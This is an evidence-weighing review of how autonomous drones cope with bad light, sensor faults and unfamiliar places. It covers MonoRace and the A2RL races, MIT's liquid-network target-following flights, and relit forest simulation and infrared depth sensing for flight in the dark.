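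Over ten recorded flights, the interference corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images. Eight flights did not crash, and in one of these the drone completed both laps with half its images corrupted. Spider's Web's *Dron pokonał mistrzów świata. Nie potrzebował nawet GPS-u* (2026), reporting on the *Science Robotics* paper, highlights this result. One of the two crashes followed a complete camera failure. In the other flight, with 75 per cent of its images corrupted, the drone finished one lap, then flew more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed through one gate and hit the next.

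MonoRace survived most of the interference because its software discarded bad data. GateNet found no gates in the corrupted parts of an image, the corner matching removed false corners, and the filter rejected positions too far from its prediction. The drone flew on its IMU between the occasional good frames. It routinely flew without measurements from many of its frames, as the semi-final shows.

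MonoRace's tolerance of interference doesn't show that it can cope with bad light, because the two problems affect the software differently. The interference came mostly during hard acceleration, so good frames usually returned before the drift grew too large, whereas dim light or a bright window may affect every frame for as long as the drone faces that way. Interference also damages an image so obviously that the network detects nothing in it, while a shadow or a bright patch could move a detected edge by a few pixels and leave a gate that still looks plausible. The filter would accept the resulting position, and would give it full weight if all the corners were visible. The result with half the frames corrupted shows that MonoRace tolerates missing images, but its handling of misleading ones remains largely untested.

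Another sensor fault caused more of the fast networks' crashes. MonoRace's accelerometer could measure up to 16 g, and hard turns combined with vibration exceeded this limit, mainly in the split-S. The readings then became wildly wrong, which made the filter's estimate wrong too. In response, the team compared each reading with the acceleration that its model of the drone predicted. When the two differed by more than 22 metres per second squared, the filter used the model's value and gave the camera more weight.

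With M17, two of four flights crashed before this correction and none of three crashed after it. Three flights are weak evidence, because a drone that crashed half the time would still finish three in a row one time in eight. The recorded data are stronger evidence. When the team replayed a crash in the split-S with the correction on, the filter followed the drone's true path into the gate, while the original estimate had drifted. The camera had given no false information in that crash, so a detector trained on more kinds of light would probably not have prevented it.

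### Square gates and unseen rivals

Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that MonoRace's vision relies heavily on rectangular gates, and write that people adapt easily to other shapes without training. They did not test this on pilots, but it is hard to doubt, since a person who has flown through a square gate can see at once that they should fly through a round one too.

MonoRace can't do this partly because of the steps that follow its neural network. Even if GateNet were trained to mark every pixel of a round gate correctly, the next step would fail because it looks for straight edges that meet at corners, and a circle has neither. The team suggests replacing several steps with a network that estimates the gate's relative position directly from the image. They expect synthetic training images for this network to be easy to make, but refining it on real flights would be harder because the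 true positions would be unknown. Azhari and colleagues also list round and triangular gates among the problems that racing drones have yet to solve.

MonoRace also cannot detect other drones. In the four-drone race of April 2025, it took off first, flew more than twice as fast as the slowest drones, caught up with the traffic and hit another team's drone. It still placed third. This weakness doesn't show in a two-drone knockout when MonoRace is far ahead of its opponent.

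### The human victory of January 2026

The league held its second season on 21 and 22 January 2026, again in Abu Dhabi. Every team had to fly identical, unmodified drones, according to TU Wien Informatics, whose students took part. The rules again allowed only one forward-facing camera and an IMU. TII's racing team set the fastest time, 12.032 seconds, ahead of the Delft laboratory's 12.832, according to the organisers' announcement in ITWeb, *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). The organisers did not give the course length, so these times cannot be compared with MonoRace's 16.56 seconds for two laps the year before.

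TII's drone then met Kim, the pilot from the hangar study, in a best-of-nine final. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that Kim often let the drone take an early lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. They were tied at four wins each when, in the last heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Kim won 5–4.

A 5–4 result is almost no evidence of which racer was better, since two evenly matched racers would be tied after eight heats more than a quarter of the time. How the drone lost is more informative. It could fly laps too fast for Kim to match easily, but its crashes counted heavily against it. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a TII researcher and a co-author of the hangar study, told Dajani that Kim had also fallen during the contest but could carry on, while the drone could not.

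The hangar study had already found this difference. The drone crashed four times. Three of those crashes were collisions with Kim, who recovered from two of them. MonoRace, like Swift, never practised recovery, because its simulator ended an attempt whenever the drone hit a gate and began each new one with the drone nearly level. A knock can also turn the camera on its mount, which makes every later position measurement slightly wrong. A person watching the video would notice the tilted view and could adjust to it.

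Al Shehhi, whose team had the fastest drone in the competition, named lighting as another weakness: "If the drone is not trained for certain lighting, it can affect the camera." The remark suggests that unfamiliar lighting was still a practical concern more than three years after Swift's races, but it is not a measurement, and Dajani's report does not link any particular crash to lighting. Al Shehhi also said that turbulence from a nearby drone can disrupt the sensors until the drone loses control. Kim felt the same turbulence and kept enough distance in the last heat to avoid it.

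Other drones were still a problem when no person was racing. When four autonomous drones took off together at the same event, two clipped gates almost immediately, another spun off course, and one finished. Dajani writes that people believed this was the first race of its kind, although MonoRace had flown in such a race nine months earlier.

An unexpected delay in sensor data can also make a drone hit a gate that its camera saw clearly. In *Illinois team looks forward to future after Abu Dhabi Autonomous Drone competition*, the Coordinated Science Laboratory reports that an American team tested its software on a supplied drone in October and found that the delays in the drone's sensor data varied too much. In simulation, MonoRace's team assumed a camera delay of 17 milliseconds, in which a drone flying at 20 metres per second moves 34 centimetres. Accounting for such delays cut MonoRace's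 simulated position error from 29 centimetres to 10. It is unclear from the published accounts of the final whether TII's drone hit its last gate because of light, turbulence, delay or too tight a line.

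## MIT's target-following drones in new seasons and places

Swift and MonoRace used vision to work out where they were, and a separate network to fly. In April 2023, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*. They trained end-to-end networks, which turn camera images directly into velocity commands, to fly to a target in a forest, then tested them on a lawn and a brick patio. "Liquid" networks, whose speed of response depends on their input, performed best.

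Chahine and colleagues concluded that liquid networks had learned the cause and effect of the task, while other networks were more easily distracted by the surroundings. The flights are fairly strong evidence that the best liquid network flew better, but much weaker evidence that learning cause and effect was the reason.

### Why copying a pilot is not enough

The networks learned by imitating a few flights by a human pilot, so their errors could compound. If a network flies a drone forward at 1 metre per second but turns it 1 degree per second too far to the right, the drone will be 0.9 metres off its path after 10 seconds and 3.5 metres off after 20 seconds, about four times as far.

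The network may not correct this as a pilot would, because a good pilot keeps the target near the middle of the picture and so records few examples of what to do when it is near the edge. *How hard is it to cross the room?* (2017) addressed this problem in networks steering a drone, using either recorded examples of recovery or DAgger.

Chahine and colleagues made recovery examples from still images. Their software repeatedly cropped a frame containing the target, moving the crop towards the target and making it smaller, then enlarged each crop to full size. The result looks like a video from a drone turning to face the target and approaching it. The software also supplied the commands. For example, it set the turn command to 0.01 times the target's horizontal distance in pixels from the centre of the image. These sequences made the training set more than 2.5 times as large.

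A later experiment by some of the same researchers shows how much such examples matter. In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024) trained liquid networks in simulation to fly to a coloured ball, turn left if it was red or right if it was blue, and continue to the next, up to 100 balls. Five trained copies reached 41.1 balls on average when their training flights started with the ball at the edge of the image. The average fell to 5.1 when the ball started no more than half as far from the centre.

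### The liquid network and its rivals

The first part of all six networks in the 2023 study was a convolutional network of the same design, which applied small learned filters across the image and reduced each frame of 256 by 144 pixels to 128 numbers. The networks differed in the second part, which combined those numbers over time and produced the commands. Training adjusted both parts together.

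The best-known of the ordinary networks was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which uses learned gates to control what its memory cell stores and clears. Two others, GRU-ODE and ODE-RNN, combined a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from frame to frame) with a differential equation. The TCN (temporal convolutional network) applied filters across a series of frames.

The remaining two were liquid networks, a design that Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, had introduced. Each unit in such a network has a state x, which changes according to

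dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) · x + f · A

Here τ is a fixed time constant, A is a learned constant, and f is a learned function of the current input and the network's state. While f is constant, x moves towards a resting value with an effective time constant of τ / (1 + τf), which is the time x takes to cover about 63 per cent of the distance to that value. If τ is 1 second and f is 0, the effective time constant is 1 second. If a change in the image raises f to 9 per second, the effective time constant falls to 0.1 seconds. The unit can therefore average out noise in a steady scene and respond quickly when something changes.

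One liquid network, the NCP (neural circuit policy), solved this equation numerically and had sparse wiring inspired by the nervous system of a small worm. The other, the CfC (closed-form continuous-time network), had similar wiring but replaced the equation with an approximate formula that is faster to compute:

x(t) = σ(−f·t) · g + [1 − σ(−f·t)] · h

The values g and h come from two small learned networks, and σ converts any number into a weight between 0 and 1. When f is positive, the weight shifts from g to h over time, and it shifts faster when f is larger.

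*Liquid AI for embodied robotics*, a commentary from another group (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), explains that a liquid network's internal state changes in flight while its learned parameters stay the same. MIT EECS's announcement, *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks*, is therefore misleading when it says that liquid networks' "parameters can change over time", unlike those of networks that learn only during training. An LSTM's state also changes in flight, and its gates also respond to the input. The clearer difference is that liquid networks account for the time elapsed between images, whereas an LSTM treats every step as equally long.

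### From the woods to a brick patio

In the main test, the drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair, with the chair in view. A flight succeeded if the drone got within 2 metres of the chair and kept it centred for 10 seconds. It failed if the drone lost the chair permanently or took more than 30 seconds to reach it. Each network flew the drone 40 times in each of four places. In a separate test in the training woods, each network flew it 10 times from each of several distances.

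| Network | Training woods | Other woods | Lawn | Patio | From 20 m | From 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid) | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% | 90% | 20% |
| NCP (liquid) | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% | 50% | 10% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 0% | 0% |
| TCN | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

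On the lawn, the CfC reached the chair in 36 of 40 flights and the LSTM in 25. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for their success rates are roughly 77 to 96 per cent and 47 to 76 per cent, so luck from flight to flight is unlikely to explain the gap. But Chahine and colleagues' claim that this level of robustness is exclusive to liquid networks is too strong, because the NCP is also liquid and did slightly worse than the LSTM on the lawn.

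The intervals also don't account for chance differences between training runs. Chahine and colleagues selected one final model of each type, and a second CfC trained on the same data might have flown better or worse. Conditions also varied between tests. The ODE-RNN did 20 percentage points better in the unfamiliar woods than in the training woods. The change of place doesn't easily explain this, but different light or wind might.

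The patio was the hardest place, partly because the researchers had put other chairs, some of them red, around the target. A person who knew which chair to look for would probably have found it easily, although the researchers did not test this. But the researchers had not specified the target to the networks, and a person who had seen only the training flights might also have wondered whether any red chair counted.

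The flights are weaker evidence about seasons. Daniela Rus, who led the work, told MIT EECS that the team could teach a drone to find an object in a forest in summer and then use it in winter. But the training images came from summer, autumn and winter, and none of the published success rates shows the effect of season alone.

### Longer flights, altered chairs and moving targets

At 20 metres, twice the usual distance, the CfC succeeded in nine of ten flights and the LSTM in none. The chair was in shade, which made it hard to detect against the brighter sky and tarmac. It was also very small in the image. If the chair was 0.8 metres wide and the camera covered 60 degrees, the chair would have been about 18 pixels across at 10 metres, 9 at 20 and 6 at 30. The CfC's two successes at 30 metres are too few to estimate its success rate there reliably.

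On the lawn, the researchers then turned the chair by 90 or 180 degrees, or covered half of it with a black curtain. The LSTM's success rate halved at both angles and fell by 60 per cent with the curtain. The CfC lost about 10 per cent when the chair was turned and still succeeded in about 60 per cent of flights with the curtain. The NCP lost around 40 per cent at 90 degrees but almost nothing at 180 degrees or with the curtain. The GRU-ODE reached the turned chair only once, which the researchers report as 2.5 per cent, implying 40 flights either at each angle or across both.

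In a longer test, the drone had to visit three chairs in turn, with other chairs and a blue bin as distractions. The CfC completed 14 of 20 flights (70 per cent), compared with 30 per cent for the LSTM. Chahine and colleagues describe the test as taking place in extremely bright sunlight, with intense glare off the chairs, but also as taking place on a cloudy day, so it is unclear what the result shows about glare. In another demonstration, the CfC flew four laps around a triangle of chairs, with a programmed 120-degree turn at each chair.

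The researchers also moved a chair from point to point while the drone followed. On the lawn, counting only flights in which the drone began to follow, the CfC followed the chair to 8.8 points on average and the LSTM to 5.8. On a sports field in glaring sun and strong wind, only the LSTM and the liquid networks began to follow. Of these, the CfC did so more than twice as often as the other two, but once following, the liquid networks got only slightly further than the LSTM. The LSTM therefore seems to have had more trouble finding the chair in those conditions than following it.

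A separate test comes closest to isolating the effect of light. The researchers altered the brightness, contrast, colour saturation or noise in images from ten recorded flights and fed the original and altered versions to each network. They added up the velocity commands to get a path for each version, then measured how far apart the two paths ended. The CfC's paths diverged least for all four changes. The LSTM was among the most stable of the other networks but did badly on the patio, so tolerance of altered brightness is a poor guide to performance in a new place.

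Steady commands score well on this measure, whether or not they are correct. A network that ignored its camera and always flew straight ahead would get a perfect score. All the networks had also trained on images with random changes of the same four kinds, so at least the smaller changes were familiar.

### Attention maps as evidence

To explain the differences, Chahine and colleagues used attention maps (also called saliency maps), which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a network. Their method, VisualBackProp, averages the activity of all the filters in each convolutional layer. It then enlarges the last layer's average to the size of the previous layer's, multiplies the two, and repeats this with the result until it reaches the first layer. A part of the image appears bright if it produced strong activity in every layer.

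In the published examples, the liquid networks' maps were bright around the chair from the start of the flight, while the other networks' maps were less sensitive to it. The maps contain information about the chair, since a hand-written rule in the three-chair test used the size of the bright patch to detect that the drone had reached a chair. The rule then made the drone climb 1.6 metres and look for the next one.

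But VisualBackProp uses only the convolutional layers and leaves out the part of the network that produces the commands, so a bright chair on the map does not show that the chair determined where the drone flew. Chahine and colleagues describe flights in which the LSTM's convolutional layers detected the chair but the drone still failed to reach it. Overlooking the chair in favour of the background therefore does not fully explain those failures.

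Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this kind of reasoning on networks that play video games. In *Breakout*, where a player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, one network's map was bright around a gap in the wall. When the researchers mirrored the wall, the bright area did not follow the gap, so the map did not show that the network had learned to aim for gaps. They also collected 46 claims that other researchers had based on such maps and found further experimental evidence for only three. They recommend using the maps to suggest explanations, then testing those explanations by changing the scene.

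In some of the MIT flights, someone moved the chair and the drone followed it. The chair's position must therefore have affected the drone's commands, and this is better evidence than any saliency map. The flights don't establish what the network recognised, since it might have learned to follow anything large and red. Image classifiers are known to learn similar shortcuts. Removing the chair from the training woods would be an informative further test, because it would show which networks still flew to the chair's usual place.

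Studies of simulated road driving also complicate the argument. *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (2024) found that networks' maps highlighted the road in summer and its edges in winter, so a map from one season may not describe a network's behaviour in another. It also found that sparse wiring made an ordinary continuous-time network's internal activity much more like a liquid network's. The wiring might therefore explain some of the liquid networks' advantage in the drone study, where both were sparse. *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (2026) supports one part of the MIT explanation, that the choice of recurrent network affects what the convolutional filters learn.

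Chahine and colleagues also make a theoretical argument, citing a proof in *Causal navigation by continuous time neural networks* (2021) that the liquid equation is a dynamic causal model under certain conditions on f. Such a model can represent the effects of outside interventions, but a network that uses it can still learn the wrong causes. If the pilot always approached the chair from the same side of a clearing, the recordings would fit both "fly to the chair" and "fly to that side of the clearing", and the network could learn the second rule.

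### Would better training data close the gap?

Chahine and colleagues found that altering the training images greatly improved the attention maps of every network, but it did not make the ordinary networks reliable in new places. This is some evidence that the type of network matters, although the alterations added new brightness levels and chair positions, not new places.

The 2024 experiments tested the LSTM more fairly. Quach and colleagues gave it the elapsed time between images as an extra input and trained five copies of it and five of a liquid network. The liquid copies reached 94.4, 94.2, 7.2, 5.1 and 4.5 balls on average, and the LSTMs reached 9.9, 9.8, 6.2, 3.3 and 0.6. The overall averages were 41.1 and 6.0, but two exceptional liquid copies produced nearly all of that difference, and the median scores, 7.2 and 6.2, are almost the same. Quach and colleagues nevertheless attribute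 most of the difference between the averages to the design of the network. Limiting where the ball appeared in the training images had reduced the liquid network's performance about as much as replacing it with an LSTM did.

The liquid networks did have a clear advantage on a real drone. The researchers built a realistic simulation of a room from 430 phone photographs, trained the networks in it, and flew each one 40 times in the real room. Trained on the same data, recorded three times a second, a liquid network succeeded in 55 per cent of flights and the LSTM in 12.5 per cent. A liquid network trained on images at irregular intervals succeeded in 75 per cent. Outdoors, that network succeeded in half of its 40 flights and the LSTM in none, but the two had different training data, so the gap can't be attributed to the network alone.

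Liquid networks also failed when the training images differed too much from the test images. In the simulated room, the network trained on realistic images reached the first ball in 96 per cent of attempts, while a network of the same design trained on plain computer graphics did so in 3 per cent.

These results suggest that both the data and the network matter. To find out whether better data would close the gap, someone would have to train several copies of each network on flights from many places and repeat the outdoor tests.

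### Visual features from pretrained models

Another way to get more varied training is to reuse a model already trained on a huge number of images. Some of the MIT researchers tried this in a system called *Flex* (Chahine, Quach and colleagues, 2024). They used a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the internet. They left its parameters unchanged and trained only a small policy that converted its output into flight commands. The pilot typed an instruction such as "Fly to the red ball".

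Such a model normally gives one description of the whole image, which contains too little information about where things are. Flex divides the image into up to 256 patches and gets a description of each. While processing one patch, it reduces the influence of the others almost to zero by adding a large negative number to the scores that determine how much they contribute. The policy needed at least 64 patches to succeed in close to 90 per cent of the simulated tests.

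The training set contained only 300 simulated flights to a red or blue ball, all in one scene. The best policy could fly to other objects, including a toy rocket and a watermelon, in a simulated stadium that was not in the training set. Its success rate fell below 90 per cent only in the stadium, where it confused purple targets with the purple background. Policies trained on a single red ball did much worse because they tended to fly to the red ball regardless of the instruction.

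The best policy was a vision transformer, a common type of image network, rather than a liquid network, and it had no memory of earlier frames. So a liquid network is not necessary for flying to familiar kinds of target in new places, at least when the visual features come from a large model. But the researchers did not compare the two approaches on the same flights. The simplest policy they tried used the same features and failed almost completely in the stadium, so good features alone were not enough.

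Chahine and colleagues report no notable failures in tests on a real campus lawn with various targets, backgrounds and lighting, but they give no success rate. The model was too large for a small drone's computer, so a ground station ran it and sent about one command a second over Wi-Fi. That is far too slow for racing and would be risky near moving obstacles.

### Independent evidence

When the 2023 study appeared, Alessio Lomuscio, a professor of AI safety at Imperial College London, called the results remarkable but said their wider value depended on other experiments confirming them. By late 2026, no other group seemed to have repeated the camera flights in a published study. Zong, Bierly and colleagues (2025) see significant potential for liquid networks outside their training conditions, but their paper, *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization*, is a review of existing studies.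 *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026) cites the drone result but does not repeat the experiment.

Liu and colleagues make the most direct criticism. They consider the evidence meaningful but limited to narrow tasks. They ask for comparisons with equal data and computing power, and for tests that remove the gates and variable time constants one at a time. Without those tests, it is hard to say which feature of the CfC helped it on the lawn.

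The closest thing to independent support comes from *LNN-Fly*, in which Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a liquid-type network to build an obstacle-avoiding policy for a drone with lidar. The drone flew indoors 20 times at different control rates without a failure. This supports the idea that such networks can cope with irregular timing, but it doesn't test camera vision in changing light. Huang and colleagues also trained the policy with sensor noise, delays and irregular timing, because they didn't think the network's design was enough by itself.

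## Forest flight in sunshine, twilight and darkness

The MIT team varied the brightness and contrast of its training images, but this cannot move a shadow from one side of a tree to the other. In *Zero-Shot UAV Navigation in Forests via Relightable 3D Gaussian Splatting*, Lv, Qian and colleagues (2026) used digital copies of real forests, where they could change the sun and sky, to train a drone with an ordinary camera. In *AsterNav*, Singh, Khobragade and Sanket (2026) built a drone that projects its own infrared light to fly in the dark.

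Changing the light during training appears to have helped, especially at twilight, though each success rate is based on only ten flights. AsterNav avoided nearly every obstacle, but it can measure distances only up to about 2 metres.

### Why a scanned forest keeps the light of one day

Gaussian splatting turns photographs of a place into a 3D model that a computer can display from new viewpoints. Quach and colleagues built their simulated room this way. The model consists of a very large number of soft, partly transparent blobs, each with a position, shape, opacity and colour. Software adjusts the blobs until views of the model match the photographs. To work out the colour of a pixel, it sorts the blobs along the line of sight from front to back and adds up their contributions:

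pixel colour = Σ cᵢ · αᵢ · (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of blob i and αᵢ is its opacity. Suppose the nearest blob has a brightness of 50 and an opacity of 0.6, and the next has a brightness of 200 and an opacity of 0.5. The first contributes 50 × 0.6 = 30 and lets through 40 per cent of the light from behind it. The second therefore contributes 200 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 40, and the blobs behind it supply the remaining 20 per cent of the mix.

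In an ordinary splat, c stores only the brightness that the camera recorded, so shaded bark and darker bark in full sun can end up as the same dark patch. A shadow on the ground is stored as if it were dark paint, so it stays there whatever time of day the simulation represents.

A policy trained in such a model can still tolerate some dimming. *SOUS VIDE* (2024) describes a drone that trained in an ordinary splat of an indoor course and then flew the real one. With the lights at 40 per cent of their original brightness, four of five flights fully succeeded, and the fifth reached the end but faced the wrong way. In still dimmer light, the drone consistently drifted off course from the start. This was an easier test than a forest at a different time of day, because dimming the lamps leaves most shadows where they were.

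### Separating the surface from the light

Lv and colleagues replaced each blob's stored colour with a product of separate parts:

blob colour = ρ · Σₘ Lₘ · Oₘ · dₘ

The reflectance ρ is a property of the surface. L describes the light from the sun and sky, with one set of values for the whole scene. O describes how much of that light the surrounding trees block, and d is a learned correction for the direction the surface faces and for light bouncing off nearby surfaces. The index m runs over spherical harmonics, which are standard patterns for describing how something varies with direction. Changing L relights every blob without moving the trees.

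Photographs alone cannot show how much of a patch's darkness comes from ρ and how much from the light. Lv and colleagues therefore estimated L beforehand and kept it fixed. They used a pretrained network that also reconstructed the sun's brightness above the camera's upper limit. They calculated O from the shape of the scene by checking which directions from each point of a 3D grid had a surface nearby.

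At the start of each simulated flight, the software rotated the sky at random, made it brighter or dimmer, and tinted it warmer or cooler. The rotation is around the vertical axis, so it changes the direction of the sun and the shadows but not the sun's height or the shadows' length. The smooth patterns and the grid probably soften the edges of shadows. The published list of randomised settings includes neither camera noise nor motion blur, both of which get worse at twilight.

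### Sixty flights under three skies

The researchers scanned ten forest scenes, each about 60 metres square, with a handheld set of cameras and a lidar. Training used the original light first and then random skies. The policy received the camera image and the drone's own state, including its position relative to the goal, and output only how fast to turn left or right. A separate controller held the height. The drone slowed automatically when it turned, so its top speed of 10 metres per second applies to straight flight.

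The real drone estimated its position from satellite navigation and an IMU, so poor light could not have disturbed that estimate. This makes its failures easier to interpret than Swift's. If light caused a crash, the policy most likely misperceived the trees.

| Light in training | Sunshine | Overcast | Twilight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 18 of 30 |
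| Random skies | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 26 of 30 |

The gap in sunshine could easily be luck. If relighting made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as large as the one at twilight about one time in 14, and a gap as large as the one across all 60 flights about one time in 25. The combined result is fairly good evidence that the second policy was better, but we can learn little from it about how much better the policy was in any one lighting condition.

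It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from relighting. The second stage of training added control delays, noisy position estimates and small errors in the camera's angle. Lv and colleagues do not say whether the policy trained in the original light was trained with these too. If it was not, they may account for part of the improvement.

A more important omission is a comparison with simple colour augmentation, like that used for MonoRace's gate detector. Software can dim or tint the images from an ordinary splat, and it needs to separate surface from light only to move the shadows. The largest improvement came at twilight, when there is little direct sun to cast hard shadows, so colour augmentation might have achieved much of it.

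Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flying in Clutter on Monocular RGB by Learning in 3D Radiance Fields*, offer some evidence against this. They trained a drone in ordinary splats and found that random colour changes alone did not transfer well to real flight. They then added a second network, trained to classify images as simulated or real from the features the policy extracted, and trained the policy to make this classification harder. The resulting drone succeeded on eight of ten real test flights at up to about 2 metres per second, and it flew smoothly while the lights went on and off. Most of its failures came from leaves that moved in the propellers' downdraught. However, the paper uses only ticks and crosses to compare the training methods on the real drone, so the size of the advantage over colour changes is unknown.

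### Shadows taken for obstacles

Lv and colleagues write that a drone could mistake the high-contrast shadows of a sunny forest for obstacles. The policy trained in the original light failed four times in sunshine and once under cloud, which fits this explanation but also fits glare or overexposure. The researchers do not report what caused any of the crashes.

*How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) shows how such a mistake can arise. It examined MonoDepth, a network trained on road scenes to estimate distances from a single image. The network judged an object's distance mainly by how low in the image the object touched the ground. When the researchers pasted a plain black triangle onto a road, the network treated it as an obstacle. When they pasted in a fridge and a dog, it failed to detect them reliably and marked the area as flat road. After they added a dark shadow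 underneath, it detected both, although it cut off the top of the fridge.

Nearly every car in the training images had a dark shadow beneath it, so a dark edge at ground level was a good sign of an obstacle. This shortcut can fail because a tree trunk's shadow across a path can create a similar edge where there is no obstacle, and an object without a strong edge at its base may go undetected. But the experiment covered only one network and one set of training images.

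Other systems make similar mistakes. *Build Once, Monitor Continuously* (2024) reports that a mapping robot mistook shadows on the floor for a door and a table. *NavSight in the Wild* (2026) tested a mobile app that highlights pavements and obstacles for people with low vision. In sunny weather, four participants noticed that tree shadows made the app misidentify the pavement. Lv and colleagues did not test human pilots, but an experienced one seems unlikely to swerve around shadows often.

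Larger and newer networks cope better with shadows. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025) tested nine depth models on computer-generated scenes and found them very robust to changes in lighting, even with strong shadows. They were less robust to camera rotation, which matters for drones because they tilt in hard turns.

*LuMon* (Sekmen, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) tested depth models on real and simulated lunar scenes and found that craters and rocks caused larger errors than shade did. But harsh light may still have been a serious problem. At a dark test site with high-contrast lighting, the models estimated distance to within 25 per cent of the true value for only 32 to 55 per cent of pixels. At a well-lit volcanic site, most models did so for nearly all pixels. The two sites differed in more than their light, so the comparison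 doesn't isolate its effect. Most of the models processed fewer than 15 images a second on a workstation graphics card, which makes them hard to use on a small, fast drone.

*MARE* (2026) found that shadows mainly led to missing distances rather than wrong ones on a simulated lunar rover with stereo cameras. Stereo software looks for the same patch in both images and may find no match in a dark area without texture. The planner can then slow down or treat the gap as unsafe. A network that uses one camera, however, normally gives a distance for every pixel, and a wrong distance may look as plausible as a right one.

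### How AsterNav measures distance in the dark

More varied training images cannot help a camera that receives no light. Singh and colleagues, at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, therefore put an infrared projector on their drone. It casts a pattern of dots onto the surroundings, and an infrared-sensitive camera photographs them through a lens focused at 0.5 metres. Dots on more distant surfaces are out of focus, and the amount of blur reveals how far away they are. For a simple lens, the diameter of the blur is

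s = f² · |Z − Z_f| / (N · (Z_f − f) · Z)

where Z is the distance to the surface, Z_f the distance at which the lens is focused, f the focal length, and N the f-number (the focal length divided by the width of the opening). AsterNav's lens has a focal length of 16 millimetres and an f-number of 1.4. Without the mask described below, a dot would blur to 0.19 millimetres on the sensor at 1 metre, 0.28 at 2 metres and 0.31 at 3 metres. The second metre adds three times as much blur as the third, which is why the method works best at close range.

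A round blur changes only in size with distance, and flaws in the lens can also change its size. The researchers therefore placed a 3D-printed mask with a pattern of openings, called a coded aperture, behind the lens. The mask makes each blurred dot change shape with distance, and it uses no power. In bench tests it gave 39 per cent better results than the open lens, according to Singh and colleagues. But when they focused the lens at 1 metre, the open lens did better because it let in more light.

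A neural network called AsterNet, running on the drone's own computer, uses the blurred dots to estimate the distance at every pixel 20 times a second. To train it, the researchers photographed the dots on a flat wall at known distances, in steps of 25 centimetres. Software cut random shapes out of these photographs and pasted them onto darkened, noisy pictures, producing 100,000 training images with known distances. The network never trained on a real scene with obstacles, because it only had to recognise how the dots blur and not objects such as trees or boxes.

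On real obstacles up to 2 metres away, its average error was 17 centimetres. A simple planner flies the drone straight ahead and moves it sideways, up or down when something comes too close.

### Flights among boxes, a rope and trees

| Scene | Light | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, indoors | below 0.001 lux | 14 of 15 |
| Dark objects and a rope, indoors | below 0.001 lux | 14 of 15 |
| Denser forest | up to 0.1 lux | 15 of 15 |
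| Sparser forest, up to 3.5 m/s | up to 0.1 lux | 5 of 5 |

A room lit to 300 lux is at least 300,000 times brighter than the indoor scenes. The researchers covered the boxes and pipes in matte black, which made them a hard test for a system that depends on reflected light. They also strung up a mostly black rope 6.35 millimetres thick. Thin obstacles are a hazard in service too, and delivery drones have hit overhead cables.

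Singh and colleagues report an overall success rate of 43 out of 45, excluding the five fast runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 85 to 99 per cent. All five fast runs succeeded, but this is weak evidence about fast flight, since a drone that failed a quarter of the time would complete five runs in a row nearly one time in four. The team stopped at five for safety, because the operator had trouble following the drone and the obstacles in the dark well enough to intervene.

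The paper gives two different causes for the failures. The results section attributes them to badly tuned settings in the planner that steers around obstacles. The discussion attributes them all to the autopilot's position hold, which lacked reliable position estimates or could not cope with strong wind. Wind is unlikely to have caused the two indoor failures, but the paper does not establish which of the other explanations is right. Neither section attributes the failures to AsterNet's distance measurements.

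If the position hold was at fault, darkness may still have contributed through another sensor. The drone limited its drift using a downward-facing camera that tracked the ground's movement, with a small LED to light the ground. Singh and colleagues describe this arrangement as far from reliable. The drone often failed to start, or drifted to one side in the wind because of bad readings.

### More kinds of light or a different sensor

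The policy trained by Lv and colleagues needs only an ordinary lightweight camera and can use distant trees to plan a turn, but it needs enough daylight to form a usable image. AsterNav works without daylight but detects obstacles only at shorter range. To stop within 2 metres from 3.5 metres per second, a drone has to brake at about 3 metres per second squared. From 10 metres per second, it would have to brake at 25 metres per second squared, about two and a half times the acceleration of gravity, even if it reacted instantly.

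AsterNav may also fail by day because sunlight contains infrared that can drown out the dots. Singh and colleagues tested their drone only in the dark, after covering nearby street lamps. *STEMbot* (2026), which describes a plant-climbing robot, calls direct sunlight a known problem for depth cameras, and the robot's builders turned off the overhead lights to get cleaner readings. A rescue drone that flew out of a dark building into the sun might therefore need an ordinary camera as well.

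Switching to an event camera is a less drastic option. In *Learning Event-based Obstacle Avoidance via Differentiable Simulation*, Shou, Ren and colleagues (2026) flew a drone with one around an obstacle in 10 of 11 attempts, and demonstrated flight at 5.8 lux without a projector. All the flights took place in one room with a single fixed obstacle. An event camera also responds to a shadow's edge much as it does to an object's, so using one does not by itself stop a drone from confusing the two.

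In near-total darkness, an event camera needs added light too. In *NightSight* (2026), Singh, Vaghasiya and colleagues, from the same laboratory as AsterNav, combined an event camera with infrared dots and a coded aperture. At 0.001 lux, the camera could not detect the scene without the dots. With them, the average error was 7 centimetres at distances up to 2.5 metres. However, the published evidence of navigation is limited to a single flight.

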